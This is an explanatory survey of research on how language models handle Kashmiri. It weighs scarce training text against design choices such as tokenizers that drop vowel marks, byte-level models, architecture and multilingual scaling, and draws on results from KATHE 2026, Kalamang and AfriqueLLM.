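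*Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* (2025) tests a way to translate the sample requests and good answers that developers train a model on after pretraining, most of which exist only in English. Ordinary translation software can spoil these by translating things that should stay as they are, such as computer code. The study uses a language model to translate only the suitable parts, compares the results with those from Google's translation service, and tests whether filtering out faulty translations helps. The selective method does better in the study's Hindi examples, but it mainly protects code and formatting, and does less for unnatural phrasing. Hindi is also an easy case, since language models already translate into it well.

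Back-translation reduces the harm from machine translation errors by keeping them in the training input. A program translates human-written sentences from the low-resource language into English, and developers then train a second model to translate that English back into the original sentences. The second model's input includes some odd English, but people wrote all the sentences it learns to produce. *KS-PRET-5M* would suit this method well, because its shuffled lines matter little to a program that translates one sentence at a time.

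*BYOL* (2026) uses back-translation for languages it classifies as having too little text to adapt a language model directly. A translator turns the user's request into English, a strong model answers it, and the translator turns the answer back. This would let Kashmiri speakers use a good model fairly soon, but the translator would still have to write good Kashmiri, which is a smaller version of the original problem.

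### Learning a language from a prompt

Developers can also put text in the prompt instead of changing the model's parameters. The best-known test of this uses Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea that barely appears on the web. A model receives a grammar book written for linguists and has to translate sentences. Early results suggested that models could learn to translate from the book.

Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, took the book apart to see which pages did the work. They separated its example sentences and word pairs, which come with translations, from its explanations of grammar. They scored the translations with chrF++, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how closely a translation matches a human one in characters and words. These are some of the results for Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024:

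| Contents of the prompt | Length in tokens | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request only | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Example sentences with word-by-word glosses | 22,700 | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| Short list of example sentences | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

The explanations take up four-fifths of the book but add almost no benefit beyond the examples. A prompt of 800 tokens scored higher than the whole book for translation into Kalamang. The results for Nepali and Guarani were similar, with the examples outscoring the full book by up to 4 points. The explanations doubled the score when the model had nothing else, but a plain word list scored higher, at 29.1. A summary of the language's grammatical features was more useful in a different task, telling a real Kalamang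 sentence from one with its words in the wrong order.

Aycock and colleagues also retrained a small translation model on the book's example sentences. It scored within 0.2 points of Gemini with the whole book when translating into Kalamang. Translated sentences were what mattered, and it made little difference whether the model got them in training or in the prompt.

The test used only 100 sentences, and the team had no Kalamang speakers to judge the output. Today's models reason much better than Gemini 1.5 Flash and may make better use of a grammar. The later papers *Cartridges* (2025) and *SIEVE* (2026) use the same test to try out ways for a model to retain a long text without rereading it for every request. *Cartridges* tests only translation into English, which a model can do without being able to write Kalamang.

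The Kalamang test helps with the dispute over data and design because only the text changes while the model stays the same. The score rises from 11 to 34 or more, so the model could handle the language once it had text to work from. But a score in the thirties is far from fluent writing, and example sentences in a prompt can't supply the thousands of word forms that a Kashmiri writer uses. A similar test for Kashmiri would probably work best with a few hundred translated sentences that have all their vowel marks. Grammatical articles such as Hook and Koul's would be useful mainly for their examples.

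### The missing Kashmiri experiment

There seems to be no published study that adds Kashmiri text to a general language model and measures how much better it writes Kashmiri. *Mark My Words* (2025) takes a similar approach, further training Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on Indian languages, with Kashmiri among those added in the third phase. But its goal is to restore missing punctuation, and it also changes the network to use the words after a gap as well as those before it. Better punctuation would be weak evidence of better writing. NVIDIA may have trained its recent models on a good deal of translated Kashmiri, but it has not measured the effect of that text separately.

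Experiments on other languages could be adapted for Kashmiri. *Merge-Based Vocabulary Extension Stalls at the Pre-Tokenizer* (2026) describes further training of small Llama and Qwen models on a gigabyte each of Nepali and English. It measures prediction error in bits per byte, so that models with different tokenizers can be compared fairly. The Llama models all got slightly worse at English, from 0.788 to around 0.80, even though half of their new text was English. In *Adapting Large Language Models to Low-Resource Tibetan* (2025), a model trains on 200,000 Tibetan texts once, in sequences of up to 8,192 tokens so that it learns from connected documents. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* keeps the share of Indian-language text constant while changing where the text comes from, though only for twelve larger languages.

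A Kashmiri version could start from an open multilingual model and leave its tokenizer as it is. Four copies would read the same number of tokens, mostly the same general text, and differ only in a small portion:

- Urdu, with no Kashmiri at all
- a quarter of *KS-LIT-3M*, about 770,000 words, with Urdu making up the rest
- all 3.1 million words of *KS-LIT-3M*
- the same amount of machine-translated Kashmiri

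The Urdu copy is necessary because any further training changes a model. All four copies would also need the same learning rate, the setting that controls how far each batch of text shifts the parameters. In *In-Place Indic Tokenizer Expansion and Continual Pretraining of Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B*, the rate that gave the best predictions was ten times the rate that best preserved the model's English. A poorly chosen rate could therefore hide the benefit of the new text.

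The simplest measure would be the penalty on Kashmiri text that none of the copies had read. The text should be newly typed, because *KS-PRET-5M* has been public since April 2026 and the original model may have seen it. Researchers could also check whether each copy gives a higher probability to *temy suuzu-kh tsi jom* ("He sent you to Jammu") than to the same sentence with *su* in place of *temy*, and repeat the test with several hundred similar pairs. Kashmiri readers would then mark errors in passages from all four copies without knowing which copy wrote each passage. The training would be cheap by current standards, and paying the readers would probably be the main expense.

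If the copy trained on all of *KS-LIT-3M* wrote much better than the one trained on a quarter of it, the obvious next step would be to collect more Kashmiri text. If case endings and word order improved but the vowel marks stayed wrong, the tokenizer would be the most likely cause. If Kashmiri readers judged the copy trained on translations to be as good as the one trained on books, the 33.1 billion translated tokens that already exist could make up much of the shortage.

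## Tokenizers: whether a model can write Kashmiri vowel marks

One Kashmiri translation system still left out three common vowel marks every time after its developer trained it further on 123,538 sentence pairs in the summer of 2026. The marks seem to have disappeared at a step before the vocabulary is used, although the developer is partly right to blame the vocabulary.

### How byte-pair encoding builds a vocabulary

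Most tokenizers build their vocabularies by byte-pair encoding or a similar method. Byte-pair encoding starts with a sample of text split into single characters. It counts how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs, joins the most frequent pair into a new token, adds that token to the vocabulary and counts again. It stops when the vocabulary reaches the size the developers chose, often between 30,000 and 250,000 tokens.

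Take the word چھُس (*chhus*, "am", as a man would say it). It has four characters: the letters چ and ھ, which together spell *chh*, the mark for *u*, and the letter س (*s*). Suppose that the sample contains only four forms of the verb "to be":

| Written | Read | Meaning | Occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|
| چھُ | chhu | is | 20 |
| چھُس | chhus | (I) am | 10 |
| چھِ | chhi | (they) are | 6 |
| چھُکھ | chhukh | (you) are | 5 |

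Three merges are enough to turn *chhus* into a single token:

| Merge | Most frequent pair | Count | *chhus* afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | | | ch / h / u / s |
| first | ch + h | 41 | chh / u / s |
| second | chh + u | 35 | chhu / s |
| third | chhu + s | 10 | chhus |

The tokenizer later applies the same merges, in the same order, to any text it meets.

Suppose someone deletes the vowel marks from the sample first. The first merge is the same, but the second joins *chh* directly to *s*, and no merged token contains a *u*. If the vocabulary includes the mark as a separate token, the tokenizer splits *chhus* into chh / u / s. If it doesn't, the tokenizer encodes the mark as bytes or replaces it with an "unknown" token.

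Something similar happens when the sample is mostly Urdu. The pair چھ is common in Urdu too, so the tokenizer merges it. It does not merge *chh* + *u*, because Urdu writers leave out the vowel mark and thousands of Urdu pairs are more frequent.

### Two and a half tokens per word

Malik and Nissar ran 500,000 characters of *KS-PRET-5M* through MuRIL's tokenizer and got 2.383 tokens per word. Earlier estimates had assumed 1.3 to 1.8, a range borrowed from other languages in Perso-Arabic script. AI companies usually charge by the token, so with a tokenizer like MuRIL's, a page of Kashmiri would cost 32% to 83% more than under those estimates. A context window of 8,000 tokens would hold about 3,400 Kashmiri words instead of 4,400 to 6,200. Many current models have far larger windows, so cost is probably the bigger problem now.

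Malik and Nissar blame the vowel marks, and a rough calculation supports them. *Koshur Diacritizer* (Malik, Nissar and Iqbal, 2026) reports that these marks make up about 12.4% of the characters in its collection of Kashmiri sentences. At that rate, *KS-PRET-5M* would have 0.67 marks per word. If each mark adds one token, the words without their marks would need 1.7 tokens each, which is within the old range. Deleting the marks from the sample and recounting the tokens would settle the question in a few minutes.

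Gorman and Pinter (2024), in *Døñ't Tòuch Mý Dïąçrıtīcs*, did just that with one sentence each in Arabic, Hebrew and Spanish. The table gives the number of tokens with the marks and without them, for the tokenizers of three well-known models:

| Sentence | LLaMA | Multilingual BERT | XLM-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 62 / 28 | 47 / 12 | 77 / 26 |
| Hebrew | 98 / 42 | 58 / 20 | 42 / 17 |
| Spanish | 63 / 62 | 61 / 60 | 57 / 56 |

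Spanish accents add almost no tokens because they are common in ordinary Spanish text, whereas Arabic and Hebrew writers use vowel marks mainly in religious and teaching material. The lowest count in the table is misleading. Multilingual BERT needed only 12 tokens for the unmarked Arabic partly because it replaced three of the words with an "unknown" token.

Malik and Nissar also say that the old multipliers understated how large Kashmiri collections are. This is true of their size in tokens, but splitting the same words into more tokens doesn't give a model more Kashmiri to learn from.

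### The missing marks at KATHE 2026

The translation system was an entry in KATHE 2026, a competition to build English-to-Kashmiri translators. The National Institute of Technology in Srinagar organised the competition with the Bureau of Indian Standards. Entries closed on 17 August 2026, and the final was planned for 21 August in Srinagar, according to Kashmir Life's *NIT Srinagar Launches National AI Challenge to Build English-Kashmiri Translation Models*.

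Aju360's *kathe-r12-200m-selected* describes the entry, which starts from a small version of IndicTrans2, AI4Bharat's model for translating between English and India's 22 scheduled languages. Its output vocabulary has 122,672 tokens. The marks for short *i*, *u* and *a* (kasra, damma and fatha) each occur in only one token, which contains just the mark, while other Kashmiri marks occur inside longer tokens.

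The model's output matched this split. The model wrote none of the three marks in 1,730 sentences, according to *kathe-r11-restorer*, which documents the other half of the system. The model wrote the marks that occur inside longer tokens slightly more often than the human translators did.

Aju360 then put the missing marks back with separate software, and the score on the competition's test set rose by half:

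| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Translation model alone | 10.00 |
| With a word list that supplies the marks | 13.52 |
| With a small neural network that supplies them | 13.99 |
| With both | 15.05 |

The score is the geometric mean of two standard measures, √(BLEU × chrF++), so a BLEU of 4 and a chrF++ of 25 would give 10. BLEU counts the words, and the runs of two, three and four words, that also appear in a human translation. If the model writes *chhus* without its *u*, BLEU counts the word as wrong, while chrF++ gives some credit for the letters that match. In BLEU, the error also prevents a match for any run that includes the word. The test sentences average 7.3 words, and a seven-word sentence has four runs of four words, all of which include the fourth word. If that word is missing a mark, none of the four runs match.

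A rise from 10 to 15 therefore doesn't mean the translations became 50% better, because they already had most of the words and Kashmiri readers cope fairly well with missing marks. All the figures come from one contestant and one set of short, everyday sentences.

Aju360 compares the 5.05 points from restoring the marks with 1.17 from better selection of training text and 0.83 from fine-tuning, which is further training on the task. The selection gave triple weight to the sentence pairs that most resembled the test, because the training sentences were about twice as long as the test sentences. Heavier weights made the score worse. The selection added no new Kashmiri, and nobody measured what another million words would have done, so the roughly four-to-one gap doesn't show that design matters more than data.

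The same page has a rare measurement of how often the model drifts into Urdu. An Urdu function word, a small grammatical word like "of" or "is", appeared in 2.7% of the model's translations and 1.2% of the human ones. So this model does drift into Urdu, though not often. This check would miss Urdu nouns and word order.

### How the restorer works

The software first looks up each word of the translation in the word list, which has about 48,000 Kashmiri forms with their marks. If the word isn't on the list, a Transformer with 3.3 million parameters takes the sentence as input and assigns one of four labels to every character: kasra, damma, fatha or nothing. The Transformer can only add marks, so it can't change the letters.

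Aju360 trained the network without hand labelling by deleting the three marks from about 60,000 Kashmiri examples and teaching it to put them back. On text it had not seen, the network restored 52% of the missing marks, and 73% of the marks it added were correct. These figures are modest, but the network handles only words that are not in the list.

A word list that stores one spelling for each unmarked form can't use the rest of the sentence to choose between *gagur* ("rat") and *gagar* ("rats"). The neural network could in principle do this, but the system never uses it for words on the list.

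One setting controls how freely the network adds marks to unlisted words. The neutral value scored 14.82 on the test set, and the value in the final system scored 15.05, the best of those that *kathe-r11-restorer* lists. Aju360 seems to have chosen it by looking at the test score, so 15.05 probably overstates the system's performance slightly. The effect is small next to the total gain. chrF++ also penalises a missing mark more heavily than a superfluous one, while for a reader a wrong mark is worse than none. Tuning a system to this score may therefore produce more wrong marks than readers would like.

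### Where the marks went

A count of exactly zero suggests that the marks never reached the model. If the training sentences had contained *chhus* with its mark, the tokenizer would have had to encode it with the bare mark, and the model would have been trained on thousands of examples of how to use it. Aju360's explanation is that the model would have to break up a word to insert a bare mark, and that this is never likely enough. Writing chh / u / s does take three tokens, but models routinely write words in three tokens.

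The way AI4Bharat prepared its text makes this likely. According to *IndicTrans2* (2023), the team built the vocabulary by byte-pair encoding from two large collections of text. It repeated the text of small languages and capped the big ones at 3 million sentences each, which gave Kashmiri more weight than it would have in an ordinary sample. Before building the vocabulary, the team cleaned the sample with the same standard steps it used on the training sentences. The paper lists spaces, special characters and punctuation among the things cleaned, but does not mention vowel marks.

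The released code, however, handles Kashmiri in Perso-Arabic script as if it were Urdu. In Kunchukuttan's *Source code for indicnlp.normalize.indic_normalize*, the Indic NLP Library's rules for Urdu delete diacritics unless the user turns this off. The setting is easy to overlook because it is named after the nukta, a dot in Devanagari and related scripts, and is off by default for every script except Urdu's. The library uses UrduHack, a toolkit for Urdu, to delete the marks. UrduHack's examples show it removing a kasra from one phrase and a fatha and a damma from another, the same three marks that the Kashmiri model never writes.

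This step makes sense for Urdu, where the marks are rare and mostly add clutter, but in Kashmiri it deletes vowels. Fine-tuning would not have helped if the new sentences went through the same step, as they probably did. Aju360 tells users to run IndicTrans2's companion software on all input and output, and *indic-nlp-library-itt*, a version of the library maintained for that software, includes UrduHack. The few bare marks in the vocabulary may have come from Arabic phrases quoted in other languages, whose cleaning rules don't remove them.

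This is still an inference, because AI4Bharat could have used different settings when it built the vocabulary. A simple test would be to switch off the deletion, repeat the fine-tuning and check whether the model writes the marks. Aju360 is right if the marks are still missing, but if they appear, the vocabulary only made them harder to write.

Another entry, Vaid and Fida's *KATHE / KatheBathe*, started from a translation model based on Google's Gemma 3, which has a different tokenizer. Its one sample translation has other Kashmiri vowel marks but none of these three, even though it includes the word for "a", اَکھ (*akh*), which careful writers mark with a fatha. A single sentence is only weak evidence. A third entry, JagadishBanoth's *NLLB-200 English → Kashmiri LoRA*, uses yet another model. Neither page gives scores, so we can't compare the three vocabularies on one test set, which would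 have been the competition's most useful comparison.

Accidents of this kind are fairly common. Gorman and Pinter report that the vocabulary of Google's mT5 model lacks two invisible characters that several South Asian languages need to display letters properly. A cleaning program presumably deleted them. They also mention a Greek model whose developers stripped all accents from its training text, although accents distinguish the Greek word for "law" from the word for "district".

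### More text or a better vocabulary

The KATHE case suggests that collecting more text may not be enough. The material AI4Bharat released did include Kashmiri with vowel marks, since Aju360 trained the restorer partly on it. If the cleaning software deleted the marks, it would have deleted them from any additional text too. New text also wouldn't change the tokenizer's vocabulary.

However, byte-pair encoding is not itself biased against Kashmiri. It merges whatever is frequent, so it would have built tokens like *chhu* if the sample had included Kashmiri with its vowel marks. The restoration was also a success for data in a way, because both the word list and the network came from Kashmiri text with the marks in place. Malik's narrow claim that the algorithm is not at fault holds up quite well here, since the problem appears to be a default setting for another language.

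Developers can also change a vocabulary after training, as Ashraf and colleagues did when they added Kashmiri letters to their speech system's list of symbols. But a new token starts with untrained parameters, so the model needs enough Kashmiri text to train them.

One common design choice can keep a tokenizer from joining vowel marks to letters, however good its training text is. Many tokenizers first cut text into word-like chunks by a fixed rule, and no merge can cross the edge of a chunk. The rule that OpenAI released with GPT-2 in 2019 accepts only letters inside a word. Unicode classes vowel marks as marks, not letters, so the rule cuts *chhus* into chh / u / s, and even a sample of perfect Kashmiri would never produce the token *chhu*. The title of *Merge-Based Vocabulary Extension Stalls at the Pre-Tokenizer* seems to refer to this obstacle, and the paper's test language, Nepali,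 also writes vowels as marks attached to letters. Newer rules often allow marks inside words.

Malik complains that leading models put diacritics in the wrong places, so these models can evidently write them. Scarce and inconsistently marked training text explains misplaced marks better than a gap in the tokenizer's vocabulary does. The KATHE case should therefore not be used to explain ChatGPT's or Claude's Kashmiri.

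### Writing in bytes

A model that reads and writes bytes has no such gaps. Unicode text stores each character of *chhus* as two bytes, so the word is eight bytes, all of which are in the vocabulary from the start. However, a plain byte model takes about four times as many steps to write the same sentence, since *KS-PRET-5M* has about 9.4 bytes per word, including spaces, compared with 2.4 MuRIL tokens.

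The diacritic restorer in *Koshur Diacritizer* is the best test of this approach on Kashmiri so far. Malik and colleagues trained ByT5-small, a byte-level Google model with about 300 million parameters, on Kashmiri sentences paired with copies stripped of their marks. They used nine-tenths of their 23,727 pairs for training. Unlike Aju360's network, the model rewrites the whole sentence, so it can change letters by accident. If it does, a final check discards the result and returns the original sentence.

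The model described in Omarrran's *Koshur Diacritizer ByT5 Small* got 20.1% of the marked letters wrong on 1,150 test sentences and restored only 12.8% of the sentences perfectly. A Kashmiri expert's ratings of 60 outputs averaged 77.5%.

The model is probably better than that. Its output stops at 256 bytes, about 126 characters, and many test sentences are longer. The evaluation counts everything after the cut as an error. In validation, a check on separate sentences during training, the error rates were much lower:

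| | Wrong, of marked letters | Wrong, of all letters |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | 10.0% | 3.8% |
| Test | 20.1% | 14.7% |

The cut is one of several reasons Malik and colleagues give for the gap, and it alone could account for nearly all of it. Suppose it removed 11.4% of the letters in the test and the model did as well on the rest as it had in validation. The error rate would then be 0.114 + 0.886 × 0.038, or 14.8%, for all letters and 0.114 + 0.886 × 0.100, or 20.3%, for marked letters. Both are very close to the reported figures. This assumes that the correct answers in validation also stopped at 256 bytes, which is common in such training software. If so, the model gets about one marked letter in ten wrong when it has room to finish.

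In validation, about 12% of words contained an error. Gorman and Pinter report just over 10% for a Hebrew system, so this is a respectable result from so few Kashmiri sentences. Most errors were marks that the model added or left out. It confused one mark with another less often, but in the test it replaced the mark that distinguishes *gagür*, the female rat, with a kasra 94 times.

It is harder to say how much using bytes contributed. Malik and colleagues recommend byte-level models for Kashmiri, but they didn't compare theirs with any other model, and one with ordinary tokens that include the marks might do as well. Restoring marks is also much easier than writing, because the words are already there. Using bytes doesn't fix bad input either. Gorman and Pinter point out that a byte-level model still treats two encodings of the same word as different.

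A comparison from another Indian language seems to go against bytes. Santali has about seven million speakers and its own script, Ol Chiki. Singh, Ekbal and Pakray (2025), in *Evaluating IndicTrans2 and ByT5 for English–Santali Machine Translation*, trained both models further on 104,451 sentence pairs. These are the scores on one of their two test sets, with BLEU first and chrF++ second:

| Model | English to Santali | Santali to English |
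|---|---|---|
| IndicTrans2 before further training | 5.5 / 35.8 | 24.8 / 51.0 |
| IndicTrans2 after further training | 7.3 / 40.3 | 26.8 / 53.9 |
| ByT5-small after further training | 2.9 / 32.6 | 5.6 / 30.2 |

Singh and colleagues conclude that byte-level modelling handles the Santali script and word forms less well. The first row of their results undermines this conclusion, because IndicTrans2 was already ahead of ByT5, the byte-level model, before training on any of their sentences. IndicTrans2 had learned to translate Santali during its original training, whereas ByT5 had learned to fill gaps in web text.

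The difference between the two translation directions supports the same conclusion. For translation from Santali into English, AI4Bharat had supplemented 25,128 sentence pairs with 9.8 million English sentences that an earlier version of the model had translated into Santali. For the opposite direction, it had only 32,346 extra Santali sentences. Before further training, IndicTrans2 beat the finished ByT5 by 20.8 chrF++ points into English and 3.2 into Santali. Relative to IndicTrans2, ByT5 therefore did worse at writing English than at writing Santali, the opposite of what one would expect if bytes were poorly suited to the Ol Chiki script.

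A length limit may also have handicapped ByT5. Singh and colleagues give the maximum as 256 characters, but ByT5's tokenizer counts bytes, and an Ol Chiki letter takes three. If the limit applied to bytes, the model had to stop after about 85 letters, while the Santali test sentences average 26 words. The study shows that IndicTrans2 is the better starting point for a Santali translator, but not whether bytes or subword tokens are better for a small language, because the two models had different original training.

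### Would equal token counts help?

Some developers try to make tokenizers fairer, so that the same content takes about as many tokens in every language. One way is to repeat text in small languages, as AI4Bharat does. Another would be to choose each new merge to help the language that currently needs the most tokens, instead of merging the most frequent pair overall. Fairer tokenizers are worth building because Kashmiri users would pay less and fit more text into the context window.

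It is much less certain that the model would also write better Kashmiri. The easiest way to lower the token count is to delete the vowel marks, which by the rough estimate above would take Kashmiri from 2.4 tokens per word to about 1.7. The tokenizer would look fairer, but the model could no longer distinguish *gagur* from *gagar*. A developer who reports tokens per word for Kashmiri should therefore also report whether the tokenizer can reproduce the text exactly, including the vowel marks.

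Longer tokens also have a drawback when text is scarce. If *chhus* and *chhukh* are single tokens, the model has to learn each one separately. If they are split into chhu / s and chhu / kh, every example of one also teaches the model something about the other, and it learns endings it can attach to other verbs. English has enough text for either method. In *KS-PRET-5M*, nearly half the distinct forms occur only once, so splitting words into stems and endings would probably suit Kashmiri better than using as few tokens as possible.

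The evidence from other languages doesn't suggest a large benefit from equal token counts either. Arnett and Bergen compared languages with different kinds of word forms and found no clear relation between the number of tokens used for the same content and how well their models predicted text. However, the models were small, and the token counts varied much less than the twofold to fourfold differences that vowel marks cause in Arabic and Hebrew. A Kashmiri tokenizer that keeps letters and marks together is still worth building, as Malik and Nissar recommend. It would reduce the computation needed for training and might well improve the placement of the marks, but it wouldn't add any training text to the five million words in *KS-PRET-5M*.

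## Experiments that vary the model design

Tokenizers are only one of the design choices that might hold Kashmiri back. Shani, Reif and colleagues (2026) make the broadest case for blaming such choices in *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models*, a review of research on why models do better in some languages than in others. They conclude that the languages themselves are rarely the reason. Gaps often shrink when researchers equalise how finely the tokenizer cuts words, how many bytes the script needs and how much content the model learns from.

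With ordinary byte-pair encoding, models predict text less well in languages that use many case endings, but the difference shrinks when the tokenizer splits words into stems and endings. Models trained on languages with a fixed word order are also worse at telling subjects from objects in languages that rely on case. Both problems could affect Kashmiri, where the forms of "he" and "you" show, for example, who sent whom to Jammu.

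Part of the dispute with Malik is about words, though. Shani and colleagues count "data exposure", or how much text in each language a model is trained on, as a design choice because developers decide how to divide training among languages. This is fair for Hindi, since developers could include far more of it than they do. But they can't include Kashmiri text that doesn't exist, so for Kashmiri, what Shani and colleagues call unequal exposure is what Malik calls a lack of data.

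They also ask a different question, whether some languages are harder for a model to learn when all are treated equally. The answer seems to be mostly no, but bad Kashmiri could still come from either the training data or the model design. They acknowledge that the models and tests they rely on may underrepresent truly low-resource languages. Better treatment could therefore close much of the gap between English and a language with billions of words of text, but still leave Kashmiri far behind.

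### Three networks, one set of Kashmiri sentences

*Deep neural architectures for Kashmiri-English machine translation* (Qumar, Azim and colleagues, 2025) compared three translation systems with different network architectures, each trained from scratch on the same 270,000 pairs of Kashmiri and English sentences. The simplest was a recurrent network, which reads a sentence one token at a time, condenses it into a summary, and writes the translation from that summary. The second added attention, which lets the system draw on every word of the original as it writes. The third was a Transformer, which uses attention throughout and doesn't need to read the words in sequence.

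The Transformer did best, with a BLEU-4 (standard BLEU) score of 0.2965, or 29.65 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. Qumar and colleagues also resampled their results to check that the differences between the systems were not due to chance.

The ranking is more trustworthy than the score. *Kashmiri-English Parallel Corpus* (Qumar, Azim and Quadri, 2024) describes a collection of the same size, almost certainly the one used in the study. It combines filtered sentences from existing collections, sentences the team prepared by hand and text scanned from print. The scanned text may well contain errors, since the major text-recognition engines don't list Kashmiri as a supported language. The released files include no separate test set. If the team drew its test sentences at random from the whole collection, the systems had probably trained on close copies of some of them, which would inflate all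 three scores. The study's title puts Kashmiri first, which usually means translation into English, so the scores probably reflect how well the systems read Kashmiri rather than how well they write it.

The study shows that the choice of network matters when the text stays the same. But nearly all current language models are already Transformers, so Kashmiri and English both have this advantage. The switch from recurrent networks to Transformers improved translation between major European languages years before anyone tried it on Kashmiri. Because it raised quality in all these languages, it cannot explain why one of them lags. Which network does better also depends on the task, since a Transformer did worse than an older network at reading whole lines of printed Kashmiri.

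### The same African text in different models

In *AfriqueLLM*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied both the training text and the model. They gave six open models from three families continued pretraining (further next-token training on text in chosen languages) on about 26 billion tokens each. The text covered 20 African languages, plus some English, French, Portuguese and Arabic to keep the models from forgetting those four languages.

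They first compared recipes for the text, using two sizes of Google's Gemma 3. These are averages over four tests, covering translation, school mathematics, general knowledge and logical inference:

| Training text | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 28.4 | 41.2 |
| Ordinary text, mostly African | 37.4 | 45.4 |
| The same, plus code, mathematics and machine-translated text | 38.4 | 47.5 |

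They then trained all six models with the last recipe. The next table gives scores before and after training, both averaged over seven tests and for two of those tests individually. The translation score comes from a program built to imitate human ratings.

| Model | Average | Translation | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.3 → 49.4 | 26.7 → 63.6 | 8.1 → 17.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 40.3 → 47.9 | 35.4 → 55.0 | 10.2 → 14.9 |
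| Gemma 3 12B | 54.8 → 58.8 | 44.1 → 65.0 | 25.2 → 32.1 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 31.5 → 54.9 | 20.2 → 59.8 | 8.3 → 33.1 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 33.5 → 59.1 | 21.1 → 62.2 | 11.2 → 39.7 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 40.3 → 63.6 | 23.8 → 63.8 | 16.6 → 45.0 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that the mixture of text matters most. This is true of the decision to train on African text at all, but adding other data to that text raised the average score by only one or two points. The choice of model made a bigger difference than these additions. Llama 8B and Qwen 8B are the same size and were trained with the same recipe, yet Qwen finished almost ten points ahead.

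This can't be credited to Qwen's architecture, because all three families are Transformers that differ in fairly small details, and their developers had already trained them on trillions of tokens of different text. Qwen's lead over Llama also varies with the task. It leads by 22 points in mathematics and 18 in reading comprehension, but Llama is slightly ahead in translation.

A comparison within the Qwen family shows how much earlier training can matter. Yu and colleagues describe Qwen 3 and its successor, Qwen 3.5, as having the same architecture, but the newer model supports more languages. Before additional training on African languages, the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 scored 31.5 and that of Qwen 3.5 scored 46.0. Afterwards, they scored 54.9 and 57.1, respectively. If the architecture is the same, differences in earlier training produced the initial 14.5-point gap, which is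 larger than the gap between the adapted Llama and Qwen. Testing the effect of architecture properly would require training networks with different architectures from scratch on the same text, which is expensive.

Yu and colleagues had three of the models translate health documents from English into five African languages. They scored the translations by how many short strings of characters matched a human version. Llama 8B rose from 17.9 to 58.5 after training on African-language text, while the adapted Gemma 12B and Qwen 14B scored 60.2 and 59.2. The three models had different networks, sizes and earlier training, but they wrote these languages about equally well once they had trained on the same text. This result supports the data explanation better than the overall averages do, because it comes closest to measuring the poor writing that people complain about in Kashmiri.

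Small differences in the translation scores mean little, however. Gemma 4B with the final recipe scored 63.2 in the first set of experiments and 55.0 in the second, apparently because the team ran it with different software.

The training also narrowed the gap with English. Qwen 8B's average in the African languages rose by 25.6 points, while its English score rose only from 78.1 to 78.7. Llama's gap narrowed partly because its English score fell by 11%.

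The benefit was mostly limited to languages in the training text. When Yu and colleagues trained Qwen 3.5 on the original 20 languages, its average score on five other African languages stayed at about 32. It rose to 48.6 when they added text in 30 more languages, including those five. The older Qwen models had gained a few points in languages they had not been trained on, so some transfer is possible, but extra training in Urdu and Hindi can't be relied on to teach a model much Kashmiri. Kashmiri would also be a harder case than any of the original 20 languages. The smallest, Tswana and Oromo, each had more than 90 million tokens of text, over seven times as many as *KS-PRET-5M*, though the counts come from different tokenizers.

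### The curse of multilinguality

Qwen 3.5's scores in its original 20 languages didn't fall when 30 more were added, although the oldest criticism of multilingual model design is that languages compete for a model's parameters. For example, Urdu sentences train the model to put the verb last, while Kashmiri sentences train it to put the verb second. A model with enough parameters can learn both orders and when to use each, but a smaller one learns them less accurately.

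The 2020 paper that introduced XLM-R, a model for 100 languages, found that adding languages at first helped those with little text, but beyond a certain number made the model worse overall. The paper called this the curse of multilinguality. XLM-R had about half a billion parameters, far fewer than current large language models.

*ATLAS* puts the curse into the scaling law:

L = L∞ + A·K^φ/N^α + B·K^ψ/D^β

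This is the 2022 formula with L∞ in place of E and a new quantity, K, the number of languages. D counts only the tokens in the language being tested. The team estimated φ at 0.11 and ψ at −0.04. Adding languages therefore increases the loss from having too few parameters but slightly reduces the loss from having too little text, because text in one language helps the model learn others.

The second effect matters more for a language with little text. The table below compares a model for one language with a model for 100, both with a billion parameters. It uses these two exponents and takes the other constants from the 2022 scaling law. The first number in each sum is the added loss from having too few parameters, and the second is the added loss from having too little text.

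| Language | Tokens | Alone | With 99 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kashmiri | 12.13 million | 0.36 + 3.94 = 4.30 | 0.60 + 3.28 = 3.88 |
| English | 1 trillion | 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52 | 0.60 + 0.13 = 0.73 |

On these figures, the curse of multilinguality harms English, while Kashmiri benefits from being trained alongside other languages. The calculation is crude, because it mixes constants from two studies and *ATLAS* assumes equal amounts of text in every language. But experiments show broadly the same pattern. *ATLAS* found that multilingual training required the most extra computing for English. In the 2023 experiments by Chang and colleagues, adding other languages helped most when the main language had little text and did harm when it had a lot.

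Shani and colleagues write that low-resource and unusual languages suffer most from the curse of multilinguality. This may be true when a small language gets only a very small share of the training, but then that small share causes part of the problem.

If the curse of multilinguality mainly hurts languages with plenty of text, removing it would improve a model's English more than its Kashmiri. The curse is therefore a poor explanation for why models write Kashmiri badly, although it is still a problem for developers.

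A shared tokenizer can't be the only cause of the curse of multilinguality, because the curse also appears in models that have no tokenizer. *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) tested models that read text as images. With training text and compute per language held constant, adding languages lowered scores on all five benchmarks. Languages in a familiar script lowered scores about as much as languages in new ones. A larger model more than recovered the losses, scoring higher than the model with the fewest languages on every benchmark.

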